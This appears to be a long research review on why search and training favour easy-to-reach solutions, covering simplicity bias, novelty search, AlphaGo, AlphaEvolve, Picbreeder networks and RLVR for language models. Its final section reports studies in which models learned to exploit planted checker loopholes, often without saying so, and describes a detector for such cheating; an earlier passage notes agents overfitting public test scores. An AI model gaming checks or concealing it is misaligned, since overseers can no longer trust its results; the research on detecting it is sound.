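With one round, the drawing is a single vertical line, and only one of the eight genes affects it. The other seven can take any of their values, so 7^7 = 823,543 genotypes produce the same line. With five rounds, every gene matters, so almost any mutation changes the drawing. A random genotype is therefore hundreds of thousands of times as likely to produce a particular single line as a particular five-round figure. But there are so many more five-round figures that a random genotype is as likely to produce some five-round figure as some single line. Likewise, in random networks, each simple function could be common even though simple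 functions as a group were rare.

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) found this preference in very different systems, including models of plant growth and financial trading. The upper bound on probability that Valle Pérez and colleagues used for neural networks also worked well for these systems. One test used RNA, a chain molecule made from four kinds of building block, which folds when some blocks pair with others. A chain of 55 blocks has about 1.3 × 10^33 possible sequences and about 10^13 possible folding patterns. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the patterns account for half of the sequences, and the most common patterns are simple.

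The imbalance grows with chain length. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common pattern is 10 orders of magnitude more frequent than the rarest for chains of 20 blocks, and over 50 orders of magnitude for chains of 100.

A strong bias does not always favour simple forms. Dingle and colleagues also tested a system that multiplies a string of bits by a table of random numbers and records which results are negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The random table is complicated, and its details determine which outputs are common. The same could happen in an engineering project if the code that turns genotypes into designs is complicated enough. The designs that evolution finds most easily might then look intricate to a person. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*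 notes that nobody has yet determined which systems favour simple outputs and which do not.

### Arriving first

Selection can spread a form through a population only after a mutation has produced it. Suppose that m mutants appear in each generation and that a fraction F of them have a certain form. In the simplest case that Schaper and Louis analyse, the form has an even chance of having appeared after

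waiting time ≈ 0.69 / (m × F) generations

With 100 mutants per generation, a form that one mutation in a thousand produces will typically appear within about 7 generations. A form that one in a billion produces takes about 7 million generations. The form's usefulness doesn't affect this waiting time, because selection can't act on a form before it appears.

F is roughly the form's overall frequency, but also depends on where the population starts. In RNA, similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so a population may have to drift through many sequences with the same folding pattern before mutation can produce a new one. Schaper and Louis estimated that waiting times in their RNA simulations differed by up to ten orders of magnitude.

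Schaper and Louis then tested a population that started with one RNA pattern and could evolve either of two fitter ones. Mutations produced one of the fitter patterns more often than the other, and no single mutation could turn one into the other. The more frequent pattern was much more likely to take over, even when the rarer one was much fitter. They call this the "arrival of the frequent".

The frequent pattern had an advantage because it usually appeared first and appeared more often. A single mutant can die out by chance even if it is well adapted, so a form that keeps reappearing has more chances to spread. Martin and colleagues found the same effect in biomorphs, where a common, moderately fit figure could take over before a fitter but rarer one.

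### Seventeen shapes out of 13 million

In these experiments, some forms were fitter than others. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) instead made many forms equally fit, so selection did not favour any one of them over the others. They simulated square tiles that stick together at matching edges, a simplified model of how proteins join to form larger complexes. Each genotype was a string of bits that described up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges could bind.

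The simulation gave the highest fitness to every shape made of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over populations, about 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. A symmetric shape can reuse the same kinds of tile and edge, so it constrains the genotype less, as does a biomorph with few rounds of branching.

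Johnston and colleagues also generated 100 million random genotypes to see which shapes mutation would produce without selection. How often a 16-tile shape appeared in this sample closely predicted how often it took over in the simulations. The bias toward simple shapes persisted when they gave shapes random fitness values or changed the mutation rate. Over 13 million solutions were equally good, but evolution repeatedly arrived at a handful that were easy to reach.

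Natural RNA molecules show a similar pattern. For molecules 126 nucleotides long, Martin and colleagues cite a comparison that grouped folding patterns by broad shape. About 10^12 shapes are possible. A database of working RNA molecules contained 68 of them, all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

### How selection reaches rare forms

Selection still matters even when mutation supplies some variants more often than others. Martin and colleagues point out that each RNA molecule in the database exists because it did something useful, and that a random sequence would probably not do the same job. Selection favored some of the common shapes over others, and some of the many sequences that fold into each shape.

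Selection can also lead a population to forms that would almost never appear by chance. Dawkins illustrated this with the 28-character line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Typing at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space would take about 27^28, or 10^40, attempts on average to produce it. If selection keeps each correct character as soon as it appears, about 27 × 28 = 756 keystrokes are enough. The line is as rare as any other string of its length, but it is easy to reach because every correct character improves the score. Thompson's circuit also became reachable only when the score rewarded small improvements.

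Where no such route exists, Schaper and Louis expect a rare but superior form to take over eventually if conditions stay the same for much longer than its waiting time. If conditions change sooner, it may never appear. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues similarly predict that early forms should generally be simpler than later ones, because evolution takes time to produce rarer variations that may be better adapted. They were responding to two researchers who had pointed out that asymmetry can be useful, for example in the brain, and they agreed with that point. They had also said in their original paper that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes.

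Another possibility is that simple forms are common because they work well. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, gives a general reason to expect this. A short program can find the best solution to a simply stated problem:

1. List every candidate.
2. Score each one.
3. Print the candidate with the highest score.

If the set of candidates and the score both have short descriptions, so does the best candidate, because a short program can score every candidate and output the best one. The program might take longer to run than anyone could wait, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only its length. The same argument applies to the worst candidate, so it doesn't show that simple forms are always good. The argument fails when the score needs a long description, as when a firm matches many people to many jobs using a long table of who suits which job.

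Many of the scores in the evolutionary anecdotes were simple, such as average speed over ten seconds, so even an exhaustive search might have returned a simple solution. This argument is weaker when the score depends on a large physics simulator, because the simulator's code, including its bugs, counts as part of the score's description.

The tile simulations avoid this ambiguity because all the 16-tile shapes were equally fit. Nobody can hold fitness equal in natural proteins. Johnston and colleagues think the bias in mutation is the main reason symmetric protein complexes are so common, but some of those complexes may also work better than the alternatives. In the anecdotes, experimenters could at least have measured the bias by building random creatures or programs before any selection and counting how many already scored well by falling over or returning an empty list. Few of the stories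 include anything like this, apart from Watson and Ficici's analysis of the spinning robots.

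## When does wide search itself produce the strange result?

Wide search produces a strange result when a system tries many alternatives, judges them only by how well they work, and finds that the best is one people would have dismissed. The clearest example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. But wide search can also lead to ordinary solutions. In one comparison, it produced a tidier network than gradient descent did.

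Systems that search widely store earlier candidates or results and use an explicit rule to send part of the search towards options that don't look best so far. Ordinary gradient descent does neither. It keeps one set of weights and overwrites it at every step.

### Rewarding difference

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a search that ignores its objective. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Six of the robot's sensors measured the distance to obstacles, and four showed the direction of the goal. The networks started small, and an algorithm called NEAT changed their weights and gradually added units and connections.

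In the ordinary version, a robot's fitness was a constant minus its distance from the goal at the end of the run. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot that drove into one could score higher than a robot that had set off on the right route. Lehman and Stanley call a score like this deceptive.

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending up where few others have:

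novelty = (1/k) × sum of the distances to the k nearest earlier end points

The comparison includes the current population and an archive of robots that were unusual when they first appeared. The score uses squared distances, so a robot that stops 2 units from each of its nearest neighbours scores 4, while one that stops 30 units away scores 900. Reaching the goal does not raise the score, and the computer checks for it only to determine when to stop the search.

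The table shows how many runs solved each maze. The third maze is the hard maze with two outer walls removed so that robots could drive out into empty space.

| Selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| By novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| By closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

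On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search was also faster on the medium maze, averaging 18,274 trials compared with 56,334 for goal-directed search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result from other mazes. In the most deceptive one, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in none.

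Wide search did not help in the third maze, where the walls were gone. A robot could always reach a new place by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. Wide search helped only when the walls left a robot few ways to reach somewhere new except by getting through the maze.

The wider search made success more likely, but it did not produce strange solutions. Successful robots typically drove straight through the maze, as the researchers had wanted, whichever method had produced them. On the medium maze, the networks from novelty search were also smaller, averaging about 25 connections compared with 67.

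Novelty search also depends on a preference for simple solutions. In another test, the researchers recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, so that two robots could differ in 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before, even though it now had far more pointless variations to explore. Lehman and Stanley suggest this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only simple behaviour. Erratic wandering generally takes a larger network, so it appears later.

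### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players usually avoid this so early because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the edge. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

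AlphaGo's model of human play also gave the move a very low probability. DeepMind had trained this model on about 30 million positions from games between strong players to predict what a person would play next. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that the probability of a human playing move 37 was about one in 10,000 according to AlphaGo.

AlphaGo played the move anyway because its model of human play only guided the search. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games the program played against itself, so its estimates were not based only on positions that people tend to reach.

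A tree search combined the two networks. In each simulation, the program followed a line of moves to a position it had not yet examined, estimated who was winning there, and updated the average result of every move along the way. At each point it followed the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the move's probability under the model of human play, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has tried few times. It starts small for a move that people rarely play, but it grows as long as the search keeps trying other moves instead.

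A search that starts from human habits can still choose a move that those habits make unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading move has a P of 0.3 and an average result of 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An untried move has a P of 0.0001, and its average counts as 0 until the search tries it. With c set to 5, the untried move scores 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and the leading move about 0.115. The scores become equal after about 46,000 simulations, and the search then tries the unlikely move. If that move turns out to average 0.3, nearly all later simulations go to it. AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most often, so with enough time it would play this one.

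The easy path for AlphaGo would have been to play the move that its model of human play rated highest, so wide exploration is a better explanation of move 37. The search did not have to look anywhere remote, because the board had only about 325 empty points then and any player could see the one AlphaGo chose. But people had no reason to keep examining a move that looked bad. We also can't tell from a single game how much of the result came from the search and how much from the self-play behind the program's judgement.

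A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It still rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, along with some variations they had not used. Human preconceptions are therefore not the only reason play looks familiar, since a search without them can also find familiar moves when those moves are good.

### Evolving programs with a language model

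Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system picks programs from its database and asks language models to modify them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
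4. The best of the correct programs go into the database for later rounds.

To stop one family of programs from taking over, the system can keep several separate populations or use MAP-Elites, which found the robot that walked on its elbows. MAP-Elites can group programs by length or complexity, for example, and keep the best in each group.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out its formulas. The saving grows when the entries are themselves tables. For tables of 1,024 × 1,024, five rounds of the new method need (48/49)^5, or about 90 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's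 method needs.

The method is unusual because it uses complex numbers even when the tables contain only ordinary ones. Mathematicians soon found another method that uses 48 multiplications without complex numbers, so this unusual feature wasn't needed to reach that count.

AlphaEvolve found the formulas by evolving a program that searched for them, rather than by modifying the formulas directly. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, designs a search strategy that a computer can then run many times with little compute. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on this idea, using a system based on an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve to look for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming a forbidden pattern.

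These systems search widely in that they try many candidates and can express almost any program. But the changes come from a language model trained on programs people wrote, so the search is far from free of human preconceptions. Random mutation, as in Thompson's circuit, has no bias towards designs an engineer would recognise.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and programming contests. The most common type of change was adjusting numerical constants. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry.

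The researchers also used a standard optimiser to adjust the constants in 36 programs taken from the middle of runs, with only 24 trials for each. They compared the adjusted program with the final result of the evolutionary run in 15 cases, and in 13 of them it did at least as well. So on these mathematical problems, the later rounds of evolution mostly achieved what simple tuning could have. A new structure that appears early in a run may still be a product of wide search, but a high final score isn't evidence of such a structure.

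Chance partly determined which breakthrough programs the search found, since many different programs would have done nearly as well. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the same prompt that had led to a new best program, it almost never wrote that program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76 per cent of the original score.

Some of the gains also came from fitting the score too closely. On at least 30 per cent of the programming contest problems they attempted, two of the four systems improved their public scores but not their results on hidden tests. A wide search is as able to find a flaw in the scoring as it is to find a good program, as the loopholes found by evolution show.

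### One skull, two networks

In move 37 and the matrix method, wide search produced something unfamiliar. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the direct route, gradient descent, gave the stranger result, at least inside the network. The paper compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs, and the other was trained by gradient descent.

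Picbreeder showed each visitor 15 pictures. The visitor picked one or more favourites, and NEAT produced 15 new pictures by mutating and combining the networks that generated them. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. Nobody set an overall goal, so a visitor whose egg happened to turn into something like a teapot could start breeding teapots. One line of descent led to a skull, and others to a butterfly and an apple.

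Each network draws only one picture. It takes a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the colour of that point. Running it on every point produces the whole picture. Every unit in the network can be inspected, because recording a unit's output at every point gives a picture of what that unit does.

For the comparison, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They took another network with the same layers and activation functions, gave it random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull's colours. They call this conventional SGD, although every step used all the points in the picture rather than a random batch. The trained network's skull looked the same as the evolved one.

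The units inside the two networks differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's units produced irregular patterns, many of which looked nothing like a skull, and the left and right sides matched only at the final output, after 12 layers.

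Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several mechanisms, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They compare a fractured entangled representation to messy code full of copied passages, and a unified factored one to a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

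The researchers also tested the networks by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made one eye wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing any weight in the trained skull network only distorted the picture. The researchers picked the paper's examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also published the complete set.

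Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one, but with each feature spread over many units. They redrew each layer using the main directions in which its outputs varied. The patterns became slightly more regular but remained far from those of the evolved network. Changing many weights together in random directions also distorted the trained skull, while the evolved one kept its symmetry. Networks with ordinary ReLU units were disordered too.

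Simplicity bias doesn't predict this difference, because both networks compute essentially the same function and would score about the same on any measure based only on outputs. They differ in how they compute it, just as two programs can give identical answers even though only one is easy to read.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which each network acquired its parts. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, and later resembled a face and then a skull. Each new feature built on the existing symmetry. Gradient descent, by contrast, reduced the error everywhere at once. Nothing rewarded the network it trained for using the same mechanism on both sides, so that network learned a separate way to draw each half.

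### What kept the evolved networks tidy?

People chose the parents in Picbreeder, so the networks' tidiness may have come from human taste rather than open-ended search. Visitors saw only the pictures, not the units inside the networks, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people are drawn to symmetry and tend to pick regular patterns early. People may also have favoured pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, and a tidy network is more likely to have such offspring.

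The two methods also differed in other ways. The evolved networks grew from small ones, while the trained networks had all their layers from the start. Evolution had already produced each picture, so a compact, orderly network for it was certain to exist. We can't tell from three simple pictures what happens in large models trained on ordinary data.

Kumar and colleagues blame the single fixed objective more than SGD. They cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards finished Picbreeder pictures, without people making the selections. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, so evolution alone did not keep networks compact when the target was fixed. But the experiment both added a target and removed the people, so it doesn't show which change made the networks larger.

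Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*) replaced the people choosing the parents with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and did not add a target. The models bred recognisable pictures, but the researchers judged the human collection more striking and more diverse. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car, while a similar line bred by the models moved in smaller steps, from a bird through parts of a car to a whole car.

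On a measure of visual variety, the models scored 0.614 in the standard set-up, and random choice scored 0.610. The search had the same number of possibilities whoever did the choosing, so much of the human collection's quality probably comes from what people noticed and kept. Earle and colleagues aimed to recreate the conditions of Picbreeder, not the tidiness of its networks, so their comparison of pictures doesn't show whether human taste is necessary for tidy networks.

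### Tidier networks from gradient descent

Other follow-ups tested whether gradient descent can produce tidy networks with guidance. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave the rest of its weights new random values and trained it. Some units became symmetric, but the trained network was less orderly than the evolved one.

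They then tried to find suitable wiring without help from evolution. They trained a dense network, repeatedly removed units that did nearly the same thing as another unit in their layer, and retrained what was left. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more regular. To score a network, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull:

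score = weights that pass the test / all non-zero weights

Networks cut down to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while networks made by removing similar units scored above zero on all three pictures. Scores also depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed from picture to picture. The test relies on a model to detect whether the object survives a small change, and it doesn't show whether the change is meaningful, such as opening the mouth. Even so, Do and colleagues show that the disorder depends partly on the architecture.

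In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley from the original comparison, changed the objective for gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the outputs of the main network's units. The main network was trained both to reduce its error on the task and to keep those outputs easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. A network trained to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular units with this added objective.

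The same method shortened the delay in grokking. On division modulo 97, a transformer with weight decay typically needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems when the researchers added the second network. This count excludes the work of training the second network. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that a tidy network may not require open-ended search, although the earlier paper had hinted that it might. The circular method for modular addition also supports this conclusion, since it is very regular and came from gradient descent with weight decay.

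Whether the tidiness has any practical use is a separate question, which Lehman and Stanley (2026) take up in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Neural networks often lose what they have learned when they train on something new. In the simplest experiment, the task is to compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign. A tidy network can do this with two ReLU units and one shared weight k:

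output = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

With k = 1, the output is 3 for both 3 and −3. Suppose the network now trains only on positive numbers and learns a slightly steeper slope. If only k changes, the slope for negative numbers gets steeper too, and returning k to 1 restores both sides. A network that handles the two sides separately has no such link, and the changes it makes for positive numbers can spoil its answers for negative ones.

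The researchers trained networks back and forth like this many times, using data from only one side, and then tested them on the other. The tidy networks forgot substantially less than those trained from scratch, and so did tidy image-generating networks. But this advantage depended on the new examples suiting the network's structure. If the slope changed too much at once, gradient descent could break the link between the two sides, and the tidy network would forget too.

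## Do today's language models search widely or take the easiest route?

Today's language models mostly take the easier route. Much of their skill at mathematics and programming comes from training in which they try many answers to each problem. In experiments on small and medium-sized models, this training has mainly made them more reliable at solutions they could already produce. Models also cheat when a flaw in the scoring lets them get a high score more quickly, although some cheating takes considerable work.

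### Learning from a checker

A language model first learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Developers can then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can decide the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it as the key driver behind models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

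Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. The computer compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. Gradient descent makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

In a common method called GRPO, the size of the push on each answer depends on its advantage:

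advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, which most require new ideas, are the most likely to get only wrong answers.

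A solution that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8 per cent chance of appearing among eight answers. Evolution has the same limitation with rare mutations. The model searches widely in the sense that it tries many candidates, but it draws them all from its current probabilities. The ordinary method has no counterpart to the bonus that made AlphaGo examine moves it had tried less often.

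### Many attempts, before and after training

Reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in games such as Go, and many researchers expected it to do the same for language models. Yue and colleagues tested this by letting models make many attempts at each problem, both before and after training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

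pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The table shows the average over both problems, in per cent.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 8 | 55 | 50 |
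| 64 | 86 | 50 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 50 |

The trained model is almost three times as good with one attempt, but it can solve only one of the problems no matter how many attempts it gets. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models from several families with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts.

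On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly everything that the trained model could. For two of these problems, the researchers also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found it similar to that of the answers the base model itself tended to write.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 25 of these, with sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

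A loss of variety explains only part of the reversal. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Letting the model write 32 answers per problem during training, instead of eight, helped only slightly. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, beat its base model at every number of attempts. It had apparently learned ways of solving problems that the base model lacked.

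Yue and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k has an obvious weakness as a measure of ability, since a program that typed at random would produce any solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They reply that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### Some solutions appear while others disappear

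However, Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend the range of problems a model could solve. An average over all problems can also hide new solutions if the model loses more old ones at the same time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found this when they followed individual problems. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 mathematics problems, making 20 passes through the set. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. Most of the gains came early, while the losses kept accumulating. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average success on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one attempt, but fell from 75.2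 to 70.6 per cent with 256.

A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. Some of the apparently new solutions may therefore be ones the model could already produce, but only rarely, before training made them more common.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model already solves some of the time. If one answer out of eight is right, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8. At that rate, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably improve its result with 256 attempts. The same updates also concentrate the model on the answers it already favours, which can crowd out rare solutions to other problems.

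To test this, they trained the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. Their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so the model can learn even then. On the harder tests, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training had no right answers to reward, so it could only make the wrong ones less likely. This is a little like novelty search, which pushed robots away from places that earlier ones had already reached.

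The researchers then built a training method that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. The table compares it with GRPO by the percentage of problems solved on two tests, MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025.

| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
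| New method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The new method was slightly less accurate on the first attempt but avoided the losses with many attempts. The improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to only three more problems solved, 19 out of 30 instead of 16. Chen and colleagues also caution that part of the gain from brief training comes from learning to format answers as the checker expects.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also stresses the loss of rare solutions and proposes another method of protecting them. It reports that most of the method's advantage came from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model already solved occasionally. The evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics tests.

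Cai and colleagues found a clearer expansion in what models could solve when a teacher model helped. They first identified the problems that each model could not solve in 256 attempts, or could solve only rarely. The teacher then wrote worked solutions for 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. They trained the model on these before continuing ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times with each of five models. On average, the share of test problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Twenty examples per round is far fewer than full distillation requires. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that the models found them through their own search.

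### Is the loss unavoidable?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that the trade-off follows from the mathematics. In his simplified model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies that it uses for all problems. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each strategy according to its average success:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(τ × average success)

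Here τ measures how long training has gone on. Suppose strategy A solves 60 per cent of the problems, strategy B solves a different 20 per cent, and the model starts by using each half the time. It then solves 40 per cent of problems on its first attempt. When τ reaches 5, it uses A 88 per cent of the time and solves 55 per cent, but its success rate on the problems only B can solve has fallen from 50 to 12 per cent.

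Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain on the first attempt must reduce success on at least one problem. If success drops on the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts (large k). This trade-off can disappear if one strategy does at least as well as the others on every problem, because the model can then use it everywhere.

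The proof explains how concentrating on successful strategies can make a model worse at some problems. It can't show whether training creates new strategies, because its simplified model contains only the initial ones. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore depends partly on the assumption that no new strategies appear, and Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that this assumption may not hold exactly.

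*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training alters the distribution of a model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. That fits the view of Yue and colleagues, but a model might still learn something new that is unrelated to recognising arithmetic errors.

By late 2026, the dispute was narrower than in 2025. Both sides accept that ordinary training concentrates a model on solutions it already favours. They disagree about how much else it does, and how much would change with more training or a different method. The detailed comparisons here involve models with at most 32 billion weights, so they can't show what much longer training does in the largest commercial systems. The easy-path explanation fits the models tested so far better, if "easy" means "already fairly likely". A long, complicated solution can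 be easy to reach in this sense, just as a common biological form can be easy for mutation to reach.

### Is cheating easier than the task?

The same training can teach a model to cheat, because the checker rewards any answer that passes. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. If so, a cheating model should need less of its reasoning to earn the reward, even when it writes a long and convincing explanation.

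Researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained models of several sizes on those tasks. In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared beside the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. One of the programming checkers accepted any program containing the word "else".

The models learned to use these loopholes, often without mentioning them. Some took an unjustified step near the end of their reasoning to reach the number beside the question. Others worked through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The researchers identified answers that depended on the disguised number by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

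Their detector cuts off the written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating model, reward | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Honest model, reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.34 |

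The honest model needs most of its reasoning, while the cheating model could have answered almost at once. The actual score is the area under the curve of reward against the amount of reasoning kept, and it works much like this average. Wang and colleagues flag an answer if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning, when they assume the model wasn't cheating.

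They compared this method with a second language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both detectors from 0 to 1, where a high score requires catching most of the cheating and raising few false alarms. In one mathematics experiment, the new method came close to 1.0, while the model reading the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In the corresponding programming experiment, the new method scored 0.6 and the model reading the reasoning scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning didn't help detect cheating, because it changed in much the same way in cheating and honest models.

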